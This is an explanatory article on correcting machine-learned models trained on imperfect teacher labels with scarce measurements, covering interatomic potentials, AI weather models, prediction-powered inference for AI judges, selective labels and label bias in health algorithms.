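A computer can run unit tests on millions of programs, but measuring the stiffness of a metal at 600 °C takes a sample, a furnace and a laboratory. For most materials, nobody has made such measurements, so scientists who build fast simulators train them mainly on calculations and correct them with the few measurements they have.

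### A network in place of DFT

To simulate a material, a program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny step and repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. Density functional theory (DFT) can supply the forces, but its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes eight times as long. A neural-network potential instead learns to predict the energy and forces, and its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

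Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, describe the usual design. For each atom, the network takes in the positions and elements of the neighbours within a fixed distance and assigns the atom a share of the energy, φ. The total energy is the sum of these shares:

E = φ(surroundings of atom 1) + φ(surroundings of atom 2) + …

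The force on an atom is minus the rate at which E changes as the atom moves. The program computes this rate by differentiating the network. Training reduces the squared differences between the network's energies and forces and those from DFT. A DFT calculation on 200 atoms supplies one energy label but 600 force labels, because each atom's force has three components.

These labels contain very little random error, so training a large network on more of them should bring it closer to DFT, including DFT's mistakes. Those mistakes depend on the functional. Most such networks have learned from PBE, which takes relatively little compute. Huang and colleagues cite a test on the formation energies (essentially the heats of formation) of 987 compounds. The average error was 194 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom for PBE and 84 for a newer functional called SCAN. For comparison, 1 kcal/mol is about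 43 meV.

### Six networks and 1,500 minerals

In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) compared simulations from six of these networks with measurements of about 1,500 minerals. They simulated each mineral for 50 picoseconds, at the temperature and pressure of the original experiment if these were known. They counted a run as failed if it broke down or ended with an error above 100%.

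The networks Orb and MatterSim completed every run, while CHGNet and M3GNet failed on more than 85% of the minerals. The four more stable networks had average density errors of up to about 10%, and even the lowest exceeded the 2 to 3% that Mannan and colleagues consider acceptable. UMA and MACE-OMAT, two newer networks trained on far more calculations, were very stable but still had density errors of 5.3% and 6.9%.

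Stiffness was harder to predict than density. Elastic constants describe how strongly a crystal resists stretching, squeezing and shearing. On 100 minerals with measured elastic constants, most of the stable networks had errors of 20 to 25% for the constant that was easiest to predict and larger errors for the others. Orb had errors above 80%, although it had never failed a simulation.

Stiffness depends on the second derivative of the energy, and differentiating can magnify a small error. Suppose the network's energy differs from DFT's by a small ripple, a·sin(x/b), as an atom moves a distance x. The force is then wrong by up to a/b and the stiffness by up to a/b². If a is 1 meV and b is 0.1 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the largest errors are 1 meV in the energy, 10 meV per ångström in the force and 100 meV per square ångström in the stiffness. Orb may have another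 problem, because it predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy.

### Separating DFT's errors from the network's

A gap between a network and an experiment can come from errors in DFT, from a poor fit to DFT, or from materials unlike any in the training data. Mannan and colleagues also looked up DFT results for 10 minerals in a public database. The average density error was 2.5% for DFT and 5.2% for the networks. The networks must have differed from DFT by at least 2.7 percentage points on average, so error inherited from DFT can't explain the whole gap. Thermal expansion, which standard DFT calculations leave out, may account for a small part of that difference. For the shear stiffness of calcite, the networks' error was 189%, compared with 2% for DFT.

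Much of the networks' own error depends on what their training data covers. Most of the six learned from a data set dominated by oxides, and all six predicted the lengths of bonds to oxygen well. Errors were larger for pairs of elements that rarely appear together in that data.

The labels were also inconsistent. The database applies a correction, called Hubbard U, to eight metals, including iron and nickel, but only in compounds with oxygen or fluorine. The network in effect learns from two inconsistent teachers and has to fit the jump between their labels. Mannan and colleagues suspect that this explains some large errors for pairs of metals that are common in the data.

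Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, provide a cleaner comparison, because they tested PBE and a network trained on PBE against the same kinds of measurement. The figures are root-mean-square errors against reference values that come mostly from experiment:

| Property | PBE calculation | Network trained on PBE | Network trained on r²SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of atoms in crystals (ångström) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
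| Resistance of crystals to compression (gigapascals) | 16.5 | 18.4 | 11.5 |
| Energy to split molecules into atoms (eV per atom) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Energy to split crystals into atoms (eV per atom) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The training data consist mostly of slightly distorted crystals. For the crystal properties in the first two rows, the PBE network has about the same error as PBE, and switching to r²SCAN, a revised version of SCAN, reduces the error substantially. The energies in the last two rows also involve isolated atoms, which the data cover poorly. For these energies, the PBE network has about twice PBE's error, and switching to r²SCAN doesn't help.

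The two kinds of error can also add up. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial network that can imitate either PBE or r²SCAN. Whichever one it imitates, it predicts that gold melts at about 830 K, well below the measured 1,338 K. Other networks fitted to PBE give 972 K. If that is close to what PBE itself would give, about 370 K of the shortfall comes from the functional and 140 K from a poor fit. For platinum, the network predicts about 1,570 K, and the measured value is 2,045 K. Calculations with a functional of the same class as PBE have reproduced the measured value, so Shinagawa and colleagues attribute the whole platinum error to the fit.

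More DFT labels can reduce errors of fit and coverage without any experiment. Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, applied a network trained on solid crystals to a liquid containing choline chloride, citric acid and metal ions. Its energy error against DFT was 21 meV per atom. They ran simulations with the network, labelled 50 snapshots with DFT and retrained the network on them, which reduced the error to 10 meV per atom. The error fell to 6 meV per atom when they instead retrained after every ten or so snapshots and used the improved network to generate the next ones. As in on-policy distillation, the student benefited from labels on situations it had produced itself.

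All of these errors are differences from DFT. Reducing DFT's own error requires a better functional or measurements.

### A better functional, then a learned correction

In *Correcting DFT formation energies towards experimental accuracy using foundational MLIPs* (July 2026), Reents, Bercx and Pizzi started with calculated formation energies for 1,384 compounds that also had measured values. The calculations used PBEsol, a version of PBE designed for solids. The researchers then recalculated the energies with a network trained on r²SCAN calculations and fitted a correction to the measurements.

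| Method | Average error against experiment (meV per atom) |
|---|---|
| PBEsol calculation | 178 |
| Network trained on r²SCAN | 85 |
| PBEsol with a learned correction | 52 |
| Network with a learned correction | 49 |

The network had less than half of PBEsol's error, but it had been trained on calculations with r²SCAN, which is more accurate than PBEsol. Shinagawa and colleagues compared a network with its actual teacher on 1,100 compounds, using some of the same measurements. Calculations with r²SCAN had an average error of 80 meV per atom, and so did the network trained on them. When the network was trained on PBE instead, its error was 162 meV per atom, so the better labels halved the error but did not make the network more accurate than its teacher.

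A better teacher also improved predictions that are impractical to make with DFT directly. Across 13 materials, including gold and platinum, the same network's average error in predicted melting points was 279 K when it was trained on PBE and 133 K when it was trained on r²SCAN.

The learned correction is an example of delta-learning, which fits a model to the difference between approximate and better values. Reents and colleagues applied it as follows:

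1. They subtracted the calculated formation energy from the measured one for about 1,100 of the compounds.
2. They described each compound by the features that the r²SCAN network computes internally, which reflect both its elements and its structure.
3. They fitted a regression that predicts the difference from these features, so that similar compounds receive similar corrections.
4. They added the predicted correction to the calculated energy of each remaining compound and compared the sum with experiment.

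They repeated this with 30 random divisions of the compounds. The figures in the table are averages over the compounds left out of the fit.

*Calibrating DFT formation enthalpy calculations by multi-fidelity machine learning* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows why it helps to learn the difference between DFT and measurement. Across 1,143 compounds, the standard deviation was 0.80 eV per atom for measured formation enthalpies but only 0.17 for their differences from DFT. DFT already accounts for most of the variation, so the regression has less to learn. The best model in the paper reduced the average error from 95.5 to 61.7 meV per atom.

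Reents and colleagues describe their final error of about 50 meV per atom as comparable to the uncertainty of the measurements. They cite an uncertainty of about 25 meV per atom, though disagreements between databases may exceed 70. Suppose the model's errors and the measurement errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped. If the measurements are typically wrong by 25 meV per atom, the model's own error would be about 43, because √(43² + 25²) is about 50. If they are typically wrong by 45, it would be only about 22. More careful measurements are therefore needed to tell how accurate the corrected values are.

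The correction also accounts for a difference in conditions that is not an error of DFT, much as MNDO's parameters accounted for vibrational energy. The calculations describe compounds at absolute zero, while most measurements apply to standard conditions, and this difference typically shifts formation energies by a few tens of meV per atom.

Making each energy more accurate can make comparisons between compounds less accurate. Suppose DFT gives two competing compounds energies that are both 100 meV too high, so the difference between them is right. If a correction lowers one by 90 meV and the other by 50 meV, both energies are closer to the truth, but the difference is wrong by 40 meV. This matters because a compound is stable only if no competing combination of compounds has a lower energy. With the strictest definition of stability, weakly restrained corrections changed whether more than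 15% of compounds were classified as stable. A stronger penalty on large corrections reduced this to below 10%, and in some cases below 5%. Some of these changes were probably right, since DFT's classifications contain errors too.

Measurements can also show how far to trust a network, even when they don't make it more accurate. Kellner and colleagues took five networks, each trained on DFT calculations that used a different functional, and weighted their predictions using reference data on 222 molecules and 44 solids. The weighted average predicted the densities of liquids about as accurately as the best single network. But the calibrated spread between predictions was larger where the errors were larger. All five functionals belong to or build on a few related families, so an error that they share would not show up in the spread.

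### Titanium

A formation energy is a single number, so a regression can correct it directly. The stiffness of a hot metal is an average over the motion of many atoms, and correcting it means changing the forces. Röcken and Zavadlav (2023), in *Accurate machine learning force fields via experimental and simulation data fusion*, did this for titanium:

1. They trained a network on the energies, forces and stresses from 5,704 DFT calculations. These covered several crystal structures, including stretched, randomly disturbed and very hot ones.
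2. They chose five measured elastic constants at each of four temperatures (23, 323, 623 and 923 K) as targets. A further target was zero pressure when the simulated crystal had its measured dimensions.
3. They simulated 256 atoms with the network and averaged over the saved states to obtain the predicted stiffness and pressure.
4. They adjusted the network's parameters to bring these averages closer to the measurements.
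5. They alternated between a round of training on the DFT data and a round on the measurements.

The fourth step requires knowing how each parameter affects an average over a long simulation. Differentiating through every time step takes too much memory, and the gradients can grow exponentially with the simulation's length. Röcken and Zavadlav avoided both problems with a method from *Learning neural network potentials from experimental data via Differentiable Trajectory Reweighting* (Thaler and Zavadlav, 2021), which keeps the saved states and changes only how much each one counts toward the average.

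At temperature T, the probability of a state with energy U is proportional to exp(−U/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. If new parameters change the state's energy to U′, its weight in the average becomes proportional to

exp(−(U′ − U)/kT)

For example, suppose a property is 100 in one saved state and 140 in another, so the average is 120. If a small change to a parameter raises the second state's energy by 0.1 kT, that state's weight falls from 1 to 0.905 and the average falls to 119. The program can differentiate this weighted average without differentiating the simulation.

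The weights are reliable only for small changes, because a few states dominate the average after a large one. Röcken and Zavadlav therefore ran a new simulation for every update. The method also ignores the order of the states, so it can't fit properties that depend on how atoms move over time, such as diffusion.

They compared three versions of the network. The energy errors are root-mean-square differences from DFT, and the other errors are average differences from experiment:

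| Training | Energy error (meV per atom) | Bulk modulus | Shear modulus | Poisson's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT only | 6.0 | 6% | 24% | 9% |
| DFT, then measurements only | 385.1 | below 3% | below 3% | below 3% |
| DFT and measurements alternately | 7.9 | below 3% | below 3% | below 3% |

The bulk modulus measures resistance to compression, the shear modulus measures resistance to a change of shape, and Poisson's ratio describes how much a stretched sample narrows. The improvement held at all 22 temperatures with measurements, although training used only four of them. Training with measurements at 323 K alone also improved the results over the whole range, but by less.

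The energy error of 385 is almost entirely a constant shift. Its root-mean-square value (385.1) and average size (384.9) are nearly equal, which is possible only if nearly all the errors are about equally large. Adding a constant to every energy doesn't change the stiffness, the pressure or the motion of the atoms, because these depend on how the energy changes when atoms move. Fitting to the measurements therefore doesn't prevent the shift, which matters when someone compares the energy with one from another source. Alternating with training on DFT data prevented the shift and made the mechanical properties only slightly less accurate.

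Correcting the stiffness did not worsen predictions of properties outside the experimental targets. All three versions reproduced the measured vibrations of the crystal and gave nearly identical structures for liquid titanium. The predicted diffusion rate in the liquid moved closer to the measured 5.3 ± 0.2 billionths of a square metre per second, from 5.70 with DFT alone to 5.19 with alternating training.

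### Diamond

Measurements can leave much more than a constant undetermined. Thaler and Zavadlav had earlier trained a network for diamond without any DFT data. They started from random parameters, added a simple classical formula to prevent unphysical behavior, and fitted the network only to the three measured elastic constants and the condition that the undistorted crystal is free of stress.

The network fit the measurements well, giving elastic constants of 1,070, 114 and 560 gigapascals, compared with measured values of 1,079, 124 and 578. But networks trained from other random starting points matched the same measurements and predicted very different vibrations. The network's predictions also departed from DFT when the simulated diamond was stretched by more than about 2%, and the diamond broke too early.

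A row of equal atoms joined by springs shows how this can happen. The springs between nearest neighbours have strength k₁, and those between second neighbours have strength k₂. Stretching the whole row lengthens a second-neighbour spring twice as much as a nearest-neighbour one, so the row's stiffness is proportional to k₁ + 4k₂. The row therefore has the same stiffness with k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 0 as with k₁ = 6 and k₂ = 1.

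When neighbouring atoms vibrate in opposite directions, second neighbours move together, so the springs between them don't stretch and the frequency is proportional to √k₁. This frequency is 23% lower in the second row than in the first. Measuring it would help to choose between the two rows, but measuring the stiffness more precisely would not.

A fit is under-determined when different models match all the data but disagree about other properties. This is more likely with a flexible student, which can represent more such models. The titanium network that was trained only on measurements after DFT pretraining still reproduced the measured vibrations. Röcken and Zavadlav suggest that pretraining had brought its parameters into a suitable region, and that training on the measurements then changed them only slightly.

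A simulator learned from calculations and corrected with measurements still depends on its teacher for any property the measurements don't constrain, so the teacher's errors can remain there. Adding a new kind of measurement can correct more of them. *Refining Machine Learning Potentials through Thermodynamic Theory of Phase Transitions* (Fuchs and Zavadlav, 2025) used measured transition temperatures as targets and corrected the model's predictions of the pressures and temperatures at which titanium changes phase. This also improved the predicted diffusion rate in the liquid.

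### Weather models trained on reanalysis

Weather forecasters have far more measurements than materials scientists, but these still leave gaps, for example in regions with few weather stations. A reanalysis fills the gaps by combining past observations with short forecasts from a physical model. The most widely used reanalysis, ERA5, gives hourly estimates of the global atmosphere from 1940 to the present. ERA5 uses an earlier version of the forecasting model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

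Most AI weather models learn from ERA5 to predict how the atmosphere will change. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that AI models now match the best physical forecasting systems and outperform them on some medium-range forecasts.

An AI model that learns to predict tomorrow's weather from today's is trained to match tomorrow's reanalysis, which includes observations made tomorrow. A physical forecast issued today can't use those observations. So when the AI model outperforms the physical model that produced its training data, it isn't a student overtaking its teacher, because the physical model's forecasts were not its labels.

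Suppose a physical model warms a region by 0.5 °C too much each day. Its five-day forecast is then 2.5 °C too warm. In the reanalysis, new observations keep correcting the temperature, so the reanalysis might always be about 0.1 °C too warm. An AI model trained on the reanalysis isn't trained to reproduce the daily drift, because the drift doesn't build up in its training data. Apart from the AI model's own errors, its five-day forecast would be 0.1 °C too warm.

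If the region had no observations, nothing would correct the reanalysis there, and the AI model would learn the physical model's errors. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) warns of this problem in places with few observations. It notes that reanalyses show a strong drying trend in the southern and central Amazon that is absent from observational records. An AI model trained on these reanalyses could learn the false trend.

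Scoring forecasts against ERA5 wouldn't reveal such errors, and it may favour models trained on ERA5. To check for this bias, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also scored some forecasts against the analyses ECMWF produces for its daily forecasts. The results were broadly consistent, so the choice of ERA5 doesn't seem to explain the AI models' performance. However, both references rely on versions of the same physical model, and the paper acknowledges that both contain errors. Comparing the forecasts directly with observations would be a more independent test.

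The same problem affects longer simulations. In *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), AI weather and climate models typically had smaller biases relative to ERA5 than GFDL-CM4, a physical climate model. Part of this advantage may come from matching ERA5 more closely, not from being more accurate. The AI models also tended to have larger biases in 2015–2024 than in 1979–2014, the period they were trained on.

Observations can correct a forecast without retraining the network. The method in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* adjusts the estimated state of the atmosphere six hours earlier so that the trained network's forecast from that state best fits the observations. This gives the forecast a better starting point but doesn't change what the network learned from ERA5 about how weather develops.

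## How many measured outcomes are needed

The number of measured outcomes needed depends on what they are used for. Twenty measured elastic constants were enough to correct the stiffness of simulated titanium, but three were not enough to determine the vibrations of simulated diamond. Checking whether a student has improved on its teacher requires some measured outcomes, but far fewer than fitting a flexible model from scratch.

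### Two truths behind the same labels

Li and Cai show why with a small example. Three independent inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the teacher's label is 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The student can use x₁ and x₂ but not x₃, so it learns 2x₁ + x₂. The true value is 0.5x₁ + x₃ in one world and exactly the opposite in the other. These are the mean squared errors:

| True value | Teacher's error | Student's error | Change |
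|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x₁ + x₃ | 3.25 | 4.25 | +1 |
| −0.5x₁ − x₃ | 11.25 | 8.25 | −3 |

As with the product term earlier, leaving out x₃ makes the student less accurate if that term is correct and more accurate if it is wrong. We can't determine which is the case from unlabelled data, even with an unlimited amount of it.

The same problem arises when choosing between teachers. If a second teacher's label is −2x₁ + x₂ − x₃, the best mixture of the two has a weight of 5/8 on the first teacher in the first world and 3/8 in the second.

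One exact measurement would be enough to identify the right world, because the true values in the two worlds always have opposite signs. If each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 5, identifying the right world with 95% confidence would take about 55 measurements.

Real problems have many possible truths, and a developer may only want to know whether the student's gain is positive. According to Li and Cai, the number of outcomes needed to tell is proportional to the variance of the noise divided by the square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many outcomes. The number needed grows much more slowly than the number of teachers judged at once. In their simulations, getting the direction of the gain right for every teacher nine times out of ten took 175 outcomes with 2 unrelated teachers and 749 with 256.

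### Many cheap labels or a few measurements

In the offset example, where the teacher's labels were 2 units too high, three measurements with a standard deviation of 3 were better than any number of those labels. With a standard deviation of 5, seven measurements are needed to bring the standard error of the mean, 5/√n, below 2. It is 2.04 for six measurements and 1.89 for seven.

That calculation is for one unknown number. A model with many parameters needs more outcomes, because estimating each parameter from noisy outcomes adds error. For a least-squares fit with d coefficients and normally distributed inputs, noise with variance σ² adds a mean squared error of σ²d/(n − d − 1), where n is the number of outcomes. With 100 coefficients and the same noise, it takes 727 outcomes to bring this error below 4, the square of the teacher's offset. Training on the teacher's labels therefore still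 gives a more accurate model when the model has many parameters, the outcomes are few or noisy, and the teacher's systematic error is small.

A developer can combine measurements with teacher labels, but pooling them with equal weight on every example is a mistake. If seven measurements are pooled with 693 teacher labels, the average is still 1.98 too high. In *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) instead give each source a fixed share of the total weight, however many examples it has. In the example, with seven measurements and unlimited teacher labels, the best share for the teacher is 47%. The typical error is then 1.37, compared with 1.89 for the measurements alone and 2 for the teacher alone.

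Calculating that share requires knowing the size of the offset, but a developer can instead try several shares and keep the one that does best on held-out measurements. Jain and colleagues tested this by classifying film reviews from one website with the help of reviews from another. A well-chosen share gave better results than either source alone, whereas pooling the two could give worse results as they added more reviews from the second site.

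Another way to reduce the number of measured outcomes needed is to train one student per teacher and use the outcomes only to choose the weights for mixing the students. Suppose the best mixture of five such students has a mean squared error of 1. By Li and Cai's formula, choosing the weights with 200 outcomes raises the error to about 1.5. Fitting 100 coefficients directly to the same outcomes would give an error of about 25, although a penalty on large coefficients would reduce it. The two methods are equally accurate at about 2,500 outcomes. With more outcomes, the direct fit is better because the mixture's error can't fall below 1.

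Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured the same trade for language models. They priced a correct label at $1 and a label from a half-billion-parameter teacher at 10 cents. An 8-billion-parameter student then trained first on the weak labels and afterwards on the correct ones. These are the best average accuracies on three yes-or-no language tasks:

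| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, only about half of the money went to weak labels. Correct labels became the better purchase once the student had learned most of what it could from the weak ones.

A pretrained student can need far fewer correct labels than its parameter count suggests, because it may have already learned the relevant distinction. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 256 correct labels were enough to elicit most of a 70-billion-parameter student's knowledge, but were not reliably enough for an 8-billion-parameter student.

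### Correcting an average

Sometimes nobody needs a better model, only a trustworthy average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap labels with a few measured outcomes:

estimate = average cheap label − average of (cheap label − measured outcome)

The first average covers the large set of cases that have only the teacher's labels, and the second covers the cases with measured outcomes. If the measured cases are a random sample, the second average estimates the teacher's bias, so subtracting it removes that bias.

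Suppose an AI judge marks 100,000 answers and passes 80% of them. People check another 400 answers, picked at random, and find that the judge wrongly passed 28 and wrongly failed 8. The judge's pass rate is therefore too high by (28 − 8)/400, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 75%.

The difference between the judge's mark and the truth has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the standard error is 0.3/√400, or 1.5 points. Chance variation in the 100,000 marks adds almost nothing to this error. The 400 checks alone would have a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/400), or 2.2 points, and reaching 1.5 points would take about 830 checks.

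The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because a worse judge only makes the differences vary more. Unlike delta-learning, which predicts a correction for each input, the method corrects only the average, so it can't be used to identify which unchecked answers the judge got wrong.

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the number of measured outcomes needed to establish a finding with and without predictions. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human-labelled images with predictions and 449 without. A finding about the activity of yeast genes took 764 measurements instead of 900. In all their applications, treating the predictions as true gave a confidence interval that did not contain the correct value.

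The measured cases must not have been part of the predictor's training data, where its errors are unusually small. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested this with house prices in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. They trained a model on 2,000 houses and used 1,000 of those houses to correct it. For three of the four quantities they estimated, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time. With separate houses for training and correction, the intervals contained it close to 90% of the time.

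Researchers can estimate in advance how many checks they need if they know roughly how accurate the predictor is. In the chatbot example, getting a standard error of 1 point takes about 900 checks with the judge and 1,875 without it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this. According to the paper, researchers who treat predictions as true labels run too few checks.

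### The limit on AI judges

Suppose the same judge marks a better chatbot, one that is right 95% of the time. The judge is again wrong on 36 of 400 checked answers, passing 12 incorrect answers and failing 24 correct ones. The corrected estimate still has a standard error of 1.5 points. Because nearly all the answers are correct, the 400 checks alone now give a standard error of only 1.1 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

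*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) fixes this by weighting the judge's contribution. At a weight of 0 the estimate uses only the checks, and at 1 it is the original method. For the better chatbot, the best weight is about 0.22, which makes 400 checks equivalent to about 430. For the first chatbot, it is about 0.81, which makes them equivalent to about 920. The judge was right on 91% of answers for both chatbots, so we can't tell from its accuracy alone how many checks it can save.

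*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited marks from the judge. The proof assumes that the marks are yes-or-no and that the answers to check are chosen at random.

The factor of two comes from the case most favourable to the judge. Suppose the judge and the chatbot are each right 95% of the time, and the judge fails every wrong answer plus an equal number of right ones. Half of its failing marks are then false alarms, so 400 checks combined with the judge's marks estimate the chatbot's accuracy about as precisely as 760 checks alone.

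In the first chatbot example, the judge was more accurate than the chatbot, with an error rate of 9% compared with 25%. The limit therefore didn't apply, and the checks could more than double in value. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises to a factor of 2/ε, which is about 5.6 here.

Their experiments suggest that even a factor of two is optimistic. On MMLU, using leading models as judges more than doubled the value of the true labels only when they judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The factor stayed below two when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, which was somewhat weaker than GPT-4. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks raised the factor, but not above two for a model stronger than the judge. A judge can save more true labels on tasks where checking an answer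 is much easier than producing it.

Using no true labels is worse. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others. Dorner and colleagues prove that scoring these models by how often they agree with the judge reverses their ranking, because the most accurate model disagrees with the judge most often.

A correction measured on one model may also be wrong for another. The judge overstated the first chatbot's accuracy by 5 points but understated the second's by 3, passing 92% of its answers when 95% were right. Reusing the first correction would put the second chatbot at 87%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates also differed between models on biology questions. The share of right answers the judge passed minus the share of wrong ones it passed was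 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for another. In one comparison, using the same correction for two models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

### Which cases to measure

Random checks fall mostly on cases the judge gets right. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) instead measure a case with higher probability when the model is more uncertain about it. They divide each measured difference by that probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

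Suppose a judge grades 90,000 clear-cut answers, with an error rate of 1%, and 10,000 ambiguous ones, with an error rate of 36%. The best plan for 400 checks samples ambiguous answers at six times the rate of clear-cut ones, so about 160 checks go to ambiguous answers and 240 to clear-cut ones. This gives a standard error of about 0.75 points, and checking answers at random would take 800 checks to reach the same standard error.

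The correction needs weights because each checked ambiguous answer represents 62.5 answers and each clear-cut one represents 375. If the judge's only errors were passing answers that should have failed, the true correction would be 4.5 points, but an unweighted average over the 400 checks would give 15 points.

In some of Zrnic and Candès's tests, the method needed over 80% fewer measurements than an estimate made without predictions. Savings like this depend on the judge being uncertain about the answers it gets wrong. If the judge is confidently wrong about an answer that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked, and that answer is checked, the error is counted as if it occurred in 10,000 answers. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that poor uncertainty scores can produce noisy estimates and wide intervals. To reduce this problem, Ma and Candès use data to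 set how strongly the scores affect which cases are measured (*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, 2026).

A model's uncertainty can also help decide which outcomes to buy for training, though the evidence for this is weaker. When Mallen and Belrose bought correct labels for the examples their student was least sure about, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% at the $257 budget. Choosing examples this way made no difference at the other budgets.

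Random measurement can miss rare cases. If a kind of input makes up 1 in 1,000 cases, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none, and a large error on such inputs would then go unnoticed. Setting aside some measurements for known rare groups avoids this, as long as the weights correct for the oversampling.

### When the outcome decides what gets recorded

Often the only measured outcomes are those an existing process happened to record. Suppose people check only the answers that users complain about, and a wrong answer is five times as likely to draw a complaint as a right one. For the chatbot that is right 75% of the time, 37.5% of the checked answers would be right. The judge would seem to overestimate accuracy by 16.5 points instead of 5, and the corrected estimate would be 63.5%. Checking more complaints would not remove this error, but it would make people more confident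 in the estimate.

Song and colleagues simulated this by making expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a recorded price. Every method they tried gave biased results, including the one that ignored predictions and used only the recorded prices. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

Weighting can correct the estimate if the chance of being recorded depends only on known characteristics, such as the topic of a question. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines these weights with predictions of the missing outcomes. The combined estimate is reliable in large samples if either the weights or the predictions are right. But if recording depends on the outcome itself, as it does with complaints, the records alone don't show how large the weights should be.

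The system being evaluated may determine which outcomes can be measured. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as the selective labels problem, which can arise in lending, medicine and criminal justice. For example, a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. If loan officers turn down people who made a bad impression in an interview, the approved borrowers may be more reliable than their files suggest. A model tested only on them could underestimate the risk of lending to other applicants with similar files.

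Checking a few hundred of the chatbot's answers at random, whether or not anyone complained about them, removes the problem. To remove it, a bank would have to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse.

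## Human judgement as the teacher

A bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repays, but for many questions the only labels are people's opinions. A student model trained on those opinions may learn their mistakes too. X-rays of arthritic knees let researchers compare training on opinions with training on outcomes, because the same knee has both an expert's opinion and the patient's own report.

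### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Radiologists grade these X-rays on a standard scale of severity. Black patients report more pain on average than other patients whose knees have the same grade. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, this difference led some people to wonder whether causes outside the knee, such as stress, made the pain worse.

Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley tested another explanation, that the grades leave out something in the knee that causes pain. They trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone, then tested it on 1,295 patients set aside at the start. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's scores for 43%. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, adjusting for the grade would reduce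 the difference to 9.1 points, while adjusting for the network's score would reduce it to 5.7.

A network trained on the grades could have averaged out the radiologists' random errors, as the models of clinicians did, but it would also have learned to ignore whatever the grading scale leaves out. The choice of patients also mattered. The network did worse when the researchers removed all minority patients from the training data than when they used equally large training sets that included them.

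More than half of the difference remained unexplained. The result also doesn't prove that the network relied only on damage to the knee, since an X-ray may contain other traces of a patient's background that help predict pain.

### Health costs instead of illness

A recorded outcome can be a worse label than an opinion if it records the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, but the developer had trained the program to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, because insurers already record costs and sicker people usually cost more.

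The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median risk score, care for Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and care for White patients $4,995. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients.

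Cost therefore measures spending accurately but measures illness with a systematic error. More billing records would only have made the program reproduce this error more precisely. A simulation replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The cost model's highest-risk patients accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the other model's, so judging the models by cost would have favoured the cost model.

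Doctors could enrol other patients whom the program flagged, but they corrected little of the error. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

Reported pain was a better label than cost, even though pain is a person's judgement and cost is an objective record. Treating a bad knee is meant to relieve pain, whereas the health systems cared about cost partly as a sign of illness.

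### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

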